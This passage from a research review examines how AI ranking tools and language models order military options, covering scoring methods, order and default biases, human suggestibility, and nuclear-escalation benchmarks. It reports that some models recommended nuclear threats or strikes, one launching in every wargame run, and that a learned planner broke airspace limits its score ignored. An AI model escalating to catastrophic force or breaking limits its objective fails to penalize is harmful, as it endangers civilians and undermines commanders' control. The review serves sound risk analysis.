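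A designer can prevent the reversal in this example by fixing the ends of each scale before any options are known, but the choice of ends may then determine the order. If effect runs from 0 to 100 and deaths from 0 to 2,000, with anything higher counted as 2,000, A beats C by 0.73 to 0.54, with or without D. If the deaths scale instead runs to a million, C beats A by 0.84 to 0.76.

### Other ways to order the options

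Suppose a hard constraint excludes any plan that would kill more than 10,000 people, which rules out D. If the software applies the constraint before it rescales the scores, A keeps its lead. If it rescales first, D is removed but the other options stay in the order that D's presence caused. Some methods use a milder rule called a veto, which keeps an option on the list but can stop it from ranking above another option that is far better on one criterion.

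A hard constraint, such as a rule that removes any plan estimated to kill more than 10,000 people, depends on estimates from people or models. A plan estimated to kill 9,900 passes, and those deaths then affect its score only through the weight given to deaths. The rule also has to specify which estimate it uses. Suppose a conventional strike would most likely kill 50 people but has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear exchange that would kill ten million. Its average toll is about 100,000, so a rule that uses the average would remove it, but a rule that uses the most likely toll would let it through.

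Ordering by one criterion first works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. If the staff puts deaths first, the order is A, C, D, however great D's military effect. Even a tiny difference in deaths then outweighs everything else, so a plan that would kill 99 people and achieve nothing would rank above A. Grouping death tolls into broad bands, and treating plans in the same band as tied, would reduce this problem. The top-ranked plan also depends on which criterion comes first. If the staff put military effect first, D would be at the top.

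Another approach, minimizing worst-case regret, doesn't require estimating how likely each future is. An option's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and that of the best available option in that future. The tool finds each option's largest regret and recommends the option whose largest regret is smallest. The next table gives invented values for A, C and D in two futures.

| Option | Value if the enemy gives way | Value if the enemy retaliates | Largest regret, A and C only | Largest regret with D added |
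|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| D | 100 | −1,000 | – | 1,040 |

The method ranks D far below A and C because its worst outcome is so bad. But including D still reverses the order of A and C. D sets a new best value of 100 for the future in which the enemy gives way, and A falls further short of that than C does. The order changes only because the table lists D as a success in that future. If the staff counted the million people D would kill in either future, D would have a terrible value in both columns and A would stay ahead of C.

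The last alternative is not to rank the options. The tool drops an option if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and shows the rest unranked. Cabral and colleagues note that the dropped options could not be the best choice under any reasonable preferences. Choosing among the remaining options involves trade-offs, which the commander weighs. Adding D cannot reverse the order of A and C, because the tool does not put them in order.

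However, a catastrophic option will usually pass this test, because it needs to be best on only one criterion, and a very destructive plan often has the greatest military effect. Both the mass-casualty strike and option D would stay on their menus. The set can also be long, because each added criterion makes it harder for one option to match another on all of them. And a screen or page still has to show one option at the top, even if the order has no meaning.

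### Scores and limits in two military models

Maathuis and Ambtman's model keeps the weighted sum but uses a "fuzzy" version of AHP to change how experts supply the numbers. Experts compare the criteria two at a time in words, and the software turns each answer into a range with a lowest, a most plausible and a highest value. It averages the experts' answers, calculates the weights and checks the comparisons for consistency. The experts compare the options on each criterion in the same way.

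The researchers tried the model on a fictional operation to stop terrorists from attacking a president with an explosive drone. The three options were to black out the capital's power grid so that the president's speech would be cancelled, to infect the drone's control station so that the drone flew at random, and to jam the drone's communications and navigation. A cyber specialist, a military operations specialist and a military lawyer judged the options on simplicity, manoeuvre, security, surprise, stealth and proportionality, which compares the military advantage with the harm to civilians. The model ranked infecting the control station first.

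The fuzzy ranges allow for experts who are unsure, but they don't change how the final sum works. Proportionality is a legal requirement, and a plan that fails it should be excluded. In this model it is one of six terms in the sum, so high scores for stealth and surprise could offset a failure. A separate machine-learning model produces the proportionality score, but the paper doesn't explain how. This matters because the top-ranked plan would leave a drone with three kilograms of explosives flying unpredictably. The trial used one invented case with no known right answer, so it shows that the software runs but not that its rankings are good.

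In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving a planning tool hard limits as well as a weighted score. Their programs learned to plan air strikes by trial and error in a commercial wargame simulator. Each program chose the routes, weapons, timing of attacks on air defences and conditions for turning back, and could also recommend standing down. The score gave a weight of 0.40 to destroying targets and 0.35 to the survival of crewed aircraft, with smaller terms for exposure to enemy defences, lost drones and decoys, fuel and timing, and none for civilian harm.

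The hard limits were separate. At least 90% of crewed aircraft had to survive, which in these small formations meant all of them. Each surviving aircraft had to finish with at least 15% of its fuel, and none could enter closed airspace.

A program that learned from the score alone earned the highest scores, but it broke at least one limit in 44% of its test missions. About three-quarters of these violations were flights through closed airspace. The score didn't penalize these flights, and the forbidden routes scored slightly higher than the permitted ones the programs found. In one scenario, staying out of closed airspace lowered the score by about 0.035 points, while the best plans scored about 0.7. A program like this could also choose a plan that killed more bystanders for an equally small gain, since bystander deaths don't affect its score.

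Bagci and colleagues also show that "constraint" can mean several things. Software can check before take-off whether a planned route crosses closed airspace, and block the plan if it does. Aircraft losses depend partly on chance, so a designer has to decide how often a plan may exceed the limit on losses. The researchers set this rate at 5% of missions. One program that had to meet the rate on average broke a limit in 3.4% of missions overall, but in 17% of missions in one scenario. An average would be a poor safeguard against catastrophic options, because low risk in many routine crises could offset a high risk in the most dangerous one.

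The researchers' own program, HardNet-PPO, chooses only from plans that have passed a separate risk model's check. Its measured violation rate stayed within 5% in every scenario, both for its top recommendation and for plans drawn at random from its other choices, which a tool might show as alternatives. Another program broke a limit in 12 of 3,000 missions when it flew its top recommendation and in 174 of 3,000 when it flew plans drawn from its wider range, so testing only the top recommendation would have missed most of that risk.

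This safety had a drawback, which was that in two of the five scenarios HardNet-PPO usually recommended standing down although a safe and effective plan existed. It had not been able to try enough risky plans in training to find the safe one. The researchers distinguish "no admissible COA exists" from "no COA has been certified yet". A commander who confuses them might give up on a mission that more simulation could have made safe, or overrule the tool and fly a dangerous plan. All the results come from a single simulator, and no planning staff has yet tried the system.

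### Language models as rankers

A language model can rank written plans without a formula and give reasons for its ranking. It has no stated weights for the criteria, so nobody can calculate how much more civilian harm would have to count before the order changed. Researchers can only vary the input and see whether the ranking changes. For example, they can reorder the options or label one of them "default", which should make little difference.

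Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between pairs of products in an online shop. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it viewed that product first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. Among 30 people who were given the same choices, the difference was 4 points, which could have been due to chance. When the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, 13 of the 17 models showed a clear order effect, and most of those favoured the second product. GPT-5 and o3 were among the four that did not show a clear effect.

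In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) ran a similar test with headphones and coffee machines. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of trials, and in about 65% when the sales message on one of the products had little influence. Position therefore mattered more when there was less to separate the options, which is also when a commander would most want a second opinion.

GPT-4o leaned towards the first product in this experiment, which showed the products as two cards in a single prompt. It clearly favoured the second product in the matched tests by Cherep, Ma and colleagues, where it browsed two web pages. A designer therefore can't assume that a correction for a model's bias in one interface will work in another.

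The obvious remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, but Buecheler and colleagues point out that averaging the results is not enough. A model that always picks the first option will choose each option half the time, so it will appear indifferent between them. A planning tool would have to show the commander when the two orders gave different answers.

Defaults can have an even larger effect. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), Cherep, Maes and Singh used a game in which players choose between baskets of hidden prizes and can pay to see what is inside. People chose a particular basket about 51% of the time when it had no label and 88% of the time when the game offered it as the default. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose the default 100% of the time, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate. The gap was wider for a suggestion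 made at the start of the game, which people followed 37% of the time and the models 62% to 99% of the time. A journal version, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, appeared in June 2026.

Following the default was often sensible because it was the basket with the most prizes, and when the models were offered it, they earned about as much as people did. But most of the models also accepted it when another basket was better.

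The wording of a default also affects how often a model chooses it. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models play two games about shared resources. In one game, each of four players decides how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a common pool. Filling in a number in advance raised the average probability that a model would choose it by 42 percentage points when the prompt told the model to select whatever number it preferred, and by 70 points when the prompt described the number as the system's suggestion. One of the suggested numbers, 26, had no justification under any strategy the researchers considered. GPT-5.4 still chose it with a probability of 27% under one wording and 88% under another that meant almost the same thing.

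The effect was weaker when the models chose from three options instead of 31, which is somewhat reassuring for military tools that present only a few options. The researchers switched off the GPT models' step-by-step reasoning to measure the probabilities, so they might behave differently in normal use.

These findings suggest that a military officer who gives a model three plans, lists the preferred one first and labels it "recommended" may get the same recommendation back, and the commander may mistake it for independent support. The size of this effect is unknown. Researchers have checked the order of answers in nuclear scenarios, but most tests of position and defaults use shopping or simple games with little at stake, and the models tested are at least a generation old. A staff can easily check its own tool by shuffling the plans, removing the labels and running the ranking again.

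## Does the way options are presented change what people choose?

Moving an option up the list or labelling it "default" can change what a language model picks. People respond to the same changes, usually less strongly, and psychologists have struggled to reproduce some of the best-known effects. Most of the evidence comes from shoppers, voters and paid online participants. A few studies have used pilots, doctors or officer cadets, and a few have included a nuclear strike among the options.

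### Order, defaults, decoys and the middle option

Elections are a good way to test the effect of order because some states randomize the order of names on the ballot. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, studied California elections from 1978 to 2002. In primaries, being listed first gave major-party candidates roughly one to three extra percentage points. In general elections, where the ballot also shows each candidate's party, they detected no effect on those candidates. Position seems to matter most when voters have little other information to help them choose. A commander may have the same difficulty with two similar convoy plans, but probably not when comparing a convoy with a nuclear strike.

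Defaults, the options that apply if the chooser does nothing, have a larger effect. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 tests in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, enough to raise an option's share from half to about three-quarters. The results varied widely, and some tests found no effect or the opposite one. Defaults worked better when people took them as advice from whoever had designed the choice. That part of the effect is the most likely to carry over to menus of military options, because a plan marked "recommended" is openly advice, whereas a strike does not normally go ahead because a commander failed to answer.

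Published averages like this one are probably too high, because experiments that find no effect often go unpublished. In *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (2022), Maier and colleagues reanalysed a large collection of "nudge" experiments, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options. After adjusting for this bias, they found no evidence that nudges work overall. They accept that some kinds may still work, and defaults are among the more likely ones.

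The evidence for decoys is weaker. In the classic version, the decoy is clearly worse than one option but not clearly worse than the other. Suppose a commander must choose between a convoy, which delivers more, and a night airlift, which loses fewer people. A staff officer adds a second convoy plan that delivers slightly less than the first and loses more ships. Nobody should choose the second convoy, but its presence can make the first more attractive. Huber, Payne and Puto reported this effect with consumer goods in 1982. But in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), Yang and Lynn made 91 attempts to produce it, and only 11 succeeded reliably. The effect appears most often when people compare options as rows of numbers, and tends to disappear when they look at pictures or already know what they want. Military staffs also compare options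 as rows of numbers in their decision matrices, so decoys may still affect their choices.

People also tend to choose the middle option. In Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992), buyers split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When the researchers added a third camera at $470, 57% chose the $240 model and only 22% the cheapest. Some buyers may have reasonably used the range of prices to judge what a normal camera costs. A commander could similarly infer that the middle option on a menu is the proportionate one, but its position shows only what other options the staff included.

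### Advice that comes first

The classic experiments on machine-drafted plans come from civil aviation. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) compared three versions of software that 30 airline pilots used to reroute a flight around bad weather. In the first, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer calculated the fuel and time. In the second, pilots could also set limits, such as how much turbulence they would accept, and ask for a route that met them. In the third, the computer proposed a route as soon as the problem appeared.

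Some of the computer's routes were poor because the software treated an uncertain forecast as certain. Pilots who saw a poor route first were more likely to accept it than pilots who first had to sketch their own. In 1997 the same team reported results from 27 airline dispatchers as well as the pilots. An early suggestion changed how people assessed the situation, how they judged the alternatives and which route they chose. The participants were professionals doing familiar work, and they had tools to explore other routes. The expert making the final decision was supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but seeing its suggestion early made that less likely.

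A more recent experiment, *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), varied only the order of reading. It used four products from Amazon, including a camera and a changing table, and 278 American participants. They read an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, and rated the product on a five-point scale after reading each. The researchers edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative.

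The AI summary moved people's ratings about 0.9 points in its own direction when they read it first, and about 0.4 points when they read it after the reviews. The customer reviews had about the same influence in either order, and they could pull people away from a first impression that the summary had created. People also misjudged what had swayed them. In about 28% of cases they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their rating more, and they made the reverse mistake in only about 5%.

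Wang and colleagues used products such as garbage bags and dog leashes, so we can infer little about decisions on war from the sizes of these effects. The setting still resembles an option paper with a cover note, except that participants had to read both parts. A president might read only the note and miss anything in the paper that would correct it.

### Recommendations or evidence alone

If early advice is a problem, a tool could organise the evidence instead of giving advice. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this with 290 people in Britain. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme ran through each set. One group had no help. Three groups received an AI recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but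 received no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. To look behind it, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true from false from how readily they say yes:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means the person needs less evidence before saying yes.

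All three kinds of recommendation lowered c from its starting point of 1.16. A bare recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which could have been chance. For illustration, a person with a d′ of 1 would accept about 25% of real themes and 5% of false ones at the starting point. After a drop of 0.34, that person would accept about 37% of real themes and 9% of false ones, which is nearly twice as many false themes as before.

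People in the experiment were very cautious to begin with, so the shift toward saying yes is an improvement if misses do more harm than false alarms. For a catastrophic option, false alarms do more harm. A commander who wrongly rejects a sound plan can often return to it, but one who wrongly approves a strike on a city cannot undo it. Explanations made the shift larger, which is awkward for the many designers who propose them as a safeguard.

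Benk and Miller add that experts were as susceptible as novices, but these experts were members of the public who knew more about the task, so the finding is weak evidence about trained officers. People shown only the evidence also took longer, spending 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those shown only a recommendation.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a different result among clinicians working under time pressure. The study had 35 clinicians from six American health systems watch 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. They had about two minutes per case to decide on treatments, including a blood transfusion and brain surgery. In some cases, the screen gathered the patient's key information as it came in. In others, it also added a recommendation at the end, which was right three times out of four.

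Clinicians with both information and recommendations had 1.8 times the odds of a correct decision, compared with clinicians who had no AI. For information alone the figure was 1.26, with an uncertainty range that included no benefit. The direct comparison between the two displays was not significant either. In a third of the decisions where a recommendation was available, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. Answers that clinicians settled while still listening to the case were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% in the information cases, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Some of that gap may arise because a late recommendation prompted people to correct early mistakes, which removed those mistakes from the count, but recommendations can't explain all of it.

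Only two decisions changed from right to wrong after an incorrect recommendation. The timing may explain this. The recommendations arrived after most clinicians had formed a view, so they worked as a second opinion. By contrast, the pilots in the flight-planning experiments saw the computer's route before forming their own view.

The clinicians disagreed sharply about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve ignored them. One junior surgeon told Mastrianni and colleagues that going against the AI would be more frightening in a real emergency, because it had presumably learned from the best standard. Others worried about the legal consequences of overruling it. A staff officer could have both worries, but a simulation without patients or superiors can't measure either.

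### Cadets and aircraft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and in 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, they kept only members of the public who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

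Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether its opinion was right.

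Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials in the main comparison, and the public did so in 9.0%, but those trials include many in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. To show that rejecting correct advice can also be dangerous, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct information from the ship's own combat system.

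The researchers conclude that the cadets were better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason. The difference between the groups looks real, but its cause is uncertain. In untimed practice rounds, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%, so the public had more reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality, and the public took the test in 2022 while the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

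The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the public. The "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, but the cadets could not have known this. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, as it would be in ordinary life. Still, a vendor's reassuring label could influence trained officers more than untrained civilians, whether or not the testing behind it was any good.

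Identifying an aircraft is also very different from choosing a course of action, because an aircraft has one correct identity and the cadets could check its features against a guide. A choice between a convoy and an attack on the blockading ships depends on forecasts nobody can check in time, and on how the commander weighs lives, speed and the risk of escalation. The cadets received one piece of advice about one question, so the experiment could not show what happens when a tool selects and orders the alternatives.

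It also could not measure failures to act when the machine gives no alert, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. An older experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, did measure them. Students monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that occasionally failed to report an event visible on the other instruments. Students without the aid caught 97% of those events, and students with it caught 59%. This may be the more important kind of mistake for AI-drafted plans, since omissions made up most of the language models' failures on the mission-analysis test MA-Bench.

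A machine's opinion can sway people even when a question has no right answer. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Before answering, some heard four other people in turn give the same unusual answer, and some heard what they believed was an AI give it. The four people were actors, and the "AI" was a set of recordings played by a researcher. When the AI gave a short philosophical reason, only a sentence or two long, it swayed people far more than when it gave only its answer, and nearly as much as the unanimous group did. A language model that drafts military options can supply a fluent reason for each one.

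### Nuclear menus

Kissinger's joke about being offered nuclear war, present policy or surrender relies on the idea that an appalling option makes the one next to it look reasonable. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on 2,957 American adults in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. Participants read about a fictional ground war with Iran, which the United States was expected to win at the cost of American lives. They could continue the war or end it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Half were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and half were told it would kill 2 million. Later, everyone learned of a revised plan and chose again, this time between the ground war and both strikes.

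| Strike offered at first | Chose it at first | Chose the smaller strike later | Chose the larger strike later | Total for a strike later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

The first row shows the results of adding a decoy, a far deadlier strike that was expected to make the smaller one more attractive. Support for the smaller strike instead fell slightly, and total support for nuclear use barely changed. Some people moved towards the smaller strike, but others rejected nuclear weapons once they saw the two death tolls together. Another 45 people switched from the smaller strike to the larger one, so a planner who adds a catastrophic option only as a decoy risks having it chosen.

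In 2025, before the research was published, Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* described it as a demonstration of the decoy effect. The published article uses a more careful term, "comparative evaluation", for the large change in the second row, where the new option was the less deadly strike.

In that group, 169 people who had preferred the ground war to killing 2 million civilians switched to killing 100,000, about one in five of those who had first chosen the ground war. One described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain". This switch can be consistent, since a person may judge that the American lives saved are worth 100,000 deaths but not 2 million. But that does not explain the difference between the two groups in the table. Both groups ended with the same three options, and chance decided which strike each saw first,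 so the totals should have been about equal if people had simply weighed the final options. Instead, seeing the larger strike first made people more willing to choose a nuclear option, with 40.0% doing so, compared with 32.2% of those who saw the smaller strike first.

An adviser could produce that sequence unintentionally. If staff present a massive strike on Monday and a "limited" one on Tuesday, they have put the president in the same position as the second group.

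The numbers shown also affected people's choices. About one person in seven preferred a nuclear strike when the article mentioned political opposition to the war but no expected American deaths, compared with more than one in five when it mentioned 100 expected deaths. Support for the smaller strike reached 50% when the expected toll was 40,000. Much of that rise reflects a real difference in the stakes, but even 100 deaths are very few compared with 100,000 or 2 million. People may grow numb to very large tolls, which matters for how a display should show them.

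The survey participants were volunteers who answered at home with no time limit. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at a peace institute in Hamburg, used a virtual-reality simulation, *The Nuclear Biscuit*, to study how people choose under something like the pressure a president would face. It is the closest anyone has come to testing a menu of catastrophic options in realistic conditions.

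The participant puts on a headset and plays the president. An alarm sounds, and officers hurry the president to a secure room where a clock is counting down from 15 minutes. Strategic Command warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles unless the president decides before the clock reaches zero. According to Salisbury CND's *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, a repost of a 2022 article, the president then sees three recommended attacks, the smallest with an estimated 5 to 15 million casualties. IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from Kütt's institute, gives a range of 5 to 45 million deaths across the options. Sirens wail as advisers talk urgently, and nobody can say whether the warning came from a technical fault or a cyberattack.

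Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's science and security program (SGS). In a 2024 talk at Stanford's CISAC, *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*, Weiner described the work as one experiment and two "controlled observations".

Most participants launched, but accounts differ on how many. In a 2021 Guardian report, reposted by ISPR as *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt says most people chose an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, puts the share who launched at two-thirds. The remaining third is more than "very few", so the two statements may refer to different groups. Princeton had expected results in 2024. In 2025 the researchers deposited transcripts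 of the sessions and interviews in a public archive, under the title *Nuclear Biscuit*, and delayed their release until that December.

Weiner told the Guardian that some people seemed to pick an option just to get the ordeal over with. According to Riles, Weiner also found that people under pressure fell back on protecting military assets rather than human lives. This is consistent with the scenario they faced, in which the warning concerned the loss of missiles, all three recommendations were attacks, and an aide asked at one point how the president could face the country after failing to respond. But an overall launch rate can't separate the effect of the options presented from the effects of the time limit, the sirens, the aide or the participants' own views about retaliation.

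In a separate survey experiment by Weiner, some participants chose only among nuclear strikes, while others had the same strikes plus an explicit option not to launch. Scientific American reports that more people declined to launch when that option was listed, and that these additional people would otherwise have picked the least deadly strike. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente write that most people choose some form of retaliation when the option is missing. Neither account gives percentages, and the full study was still an unpublished manuscript when Slovic and his colleagues listed it in early 2026.

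Weiner's explanation is that people in a crisis lack the presence of mind to ask for something that isn't on the list. A simpler explanation is that people taking a survey assume they must choose one of the listed answers. The effect could be smaller for presidents, who know they can refuse every option, or larger, because they may face a countdown that survey respondents don't. The result is directly relevant to tools that follow military doctrine, whose screening tests tend to exclude waiting.

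Senior officials have tried a virtual reality simulation of a nuclear crisis. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* describes sessions in 2020 for government officials and security experts, and IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill* reports that more than 30 senior congressional staff tried it in January 2022. These were demonstrations, and the organisers' accounts do not report what the participants chose.

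The best evidence that office-holders are no less suggestible than other people comes from civil policy. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more likely than ordinary citizens to stick with a policy when it was presented as the status quo, and the wording of a risk strongly affected their choices. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment in which serving commanders, ministers or heads of government chose from a machine-ranked list that included a catastrophic option. The effects of that option's rank and label, and of adding an explicit option to wait, have therefore not been measured in the people who would make these decisions.

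## How often do language models propose catastrophic actions?

How often language models propose catastrophic actions depends heavily on how researchers test them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to advise real states in nuclear crises and gave it four options short of nuclear use. The model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 0.01% of its answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) put the same model in a board game, told it to win, and offered a nuclear strike that ended the game at no risk. The model launched a nuclear strike in all 90 of its English-language runs.

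Much of this research builds on a simulation by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. One model at a time played all eight nations in an invented world for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The prompts warned that the actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, a move to more intense or dangerous conflict, with sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Nations tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated the most, as Elbaum and Panter (2025) note in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. It was also the only model that had not been trained with human ratings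 to give more helpful and harmless answers.

Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with human national-security experts in a US-China crisis scenario that offered no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues summarize the study as finding that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that the models' choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. The human comparison is valuable because none of the more recent tests described below includes one.

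### One question at a time

Jensen and colleagues work at CSIS and at Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate in a crisis. The others concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build a bomb. The researchers changed the state and added sentences to turn these scenarios into 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

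Each escalation scenario has five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. Gemini rejected a nuclear first strike as "disproportionate" and recommended threatening one if the attacks continued.

The nuclear-option rate is the share of answers in which a model chooses to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The table gives this rate for the escalation scenarios and shows how often a model changed its answer when asked the same question again.

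| Model | Nuclear-option rate | Nuclear use alone | Prompts with the same answer in all five runs | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 22.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.5% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
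| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8.3% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |

Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest threats this readily could help normalize them. Recommendations to actually use nuclear weapons were rare, but a busy staff might ask many questions. If each question carried an independent 1% chance of such a recommendation, a staff that asked 100 questions would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

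The models also often changed their answers when given the same prompt again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and on 11% it chose both "no escalation" and a nuclear option. For DeepSeek, 78% of nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. An officer who asks only once can't know what the next run would have recommended. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

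The nuclear-option rate varied widely with the state the model advised. Averaged across the models, it was 31.1% for North Korea, 19.9% for Pakistan, 12.3% for China and 9.6% for the United States. GLM chose a nuclear option in 55% of its answers for North Korea. Claude was the exception to this pattern, with its highest rates for Pakistan and France.

These differences aren't necessarily bias. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some models' outputs mentioned China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The 9.6% figure is the relevant one for a tool that drafts American options. But if the same model were used to play North Korea in a staff's war game, it would choose nuclear options about three times as often, and the benchmark can't show whether that is realistic.

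Jensen and colleagues also tested whether a prompt that mentions a nuclear strike makes a model more likely to choose one. To each scenario they added a sentence describing a threat to the state's survival and another that mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, for example by reporting that some decision-makers favoured it. The nuclear-option rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. When the second sentence mentioned a smaller, tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly, by 5.4 points. The sentence about survival never appeared alone, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of mentioning the strike. Still, meeting notes fed to a planning tool could contain sentences like these even if nobody meant to influence it.

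Two checks support the results. The researchers shuffled the options in every run, and in the escalation scenarios the models chose each of the five positions between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position had no effect. They also reran 17 prompts with "None of the above" added and asked for an alternative. The models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on other subjects. Their alternatives mostly combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 alternatives contained a nuclear element.

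The benchmark's fixed list of options limits what it can show. The list has one option for restraint and four for threats or force, and it leaves out private messages to the enemy, consulting allies and asking for more information. In a scenario about another state's nuclear materials, DeepSeek answered "D", meaning diplomacy, although the list ended at C. The researchers had to record this as a failure to answer.

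A model's behaviour in a crisis is also a poor predictor of its advice on other nuclear questions. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, at 58%, but advised against cooperating on arms control 69% of the time. All eight models advised states against building nuclear weapons in at least about 99% of their answers.

### Crises that run for many turns

Games can show how models act when an opponent responds, which a single question can't. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two invented superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pairing of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action,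 which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

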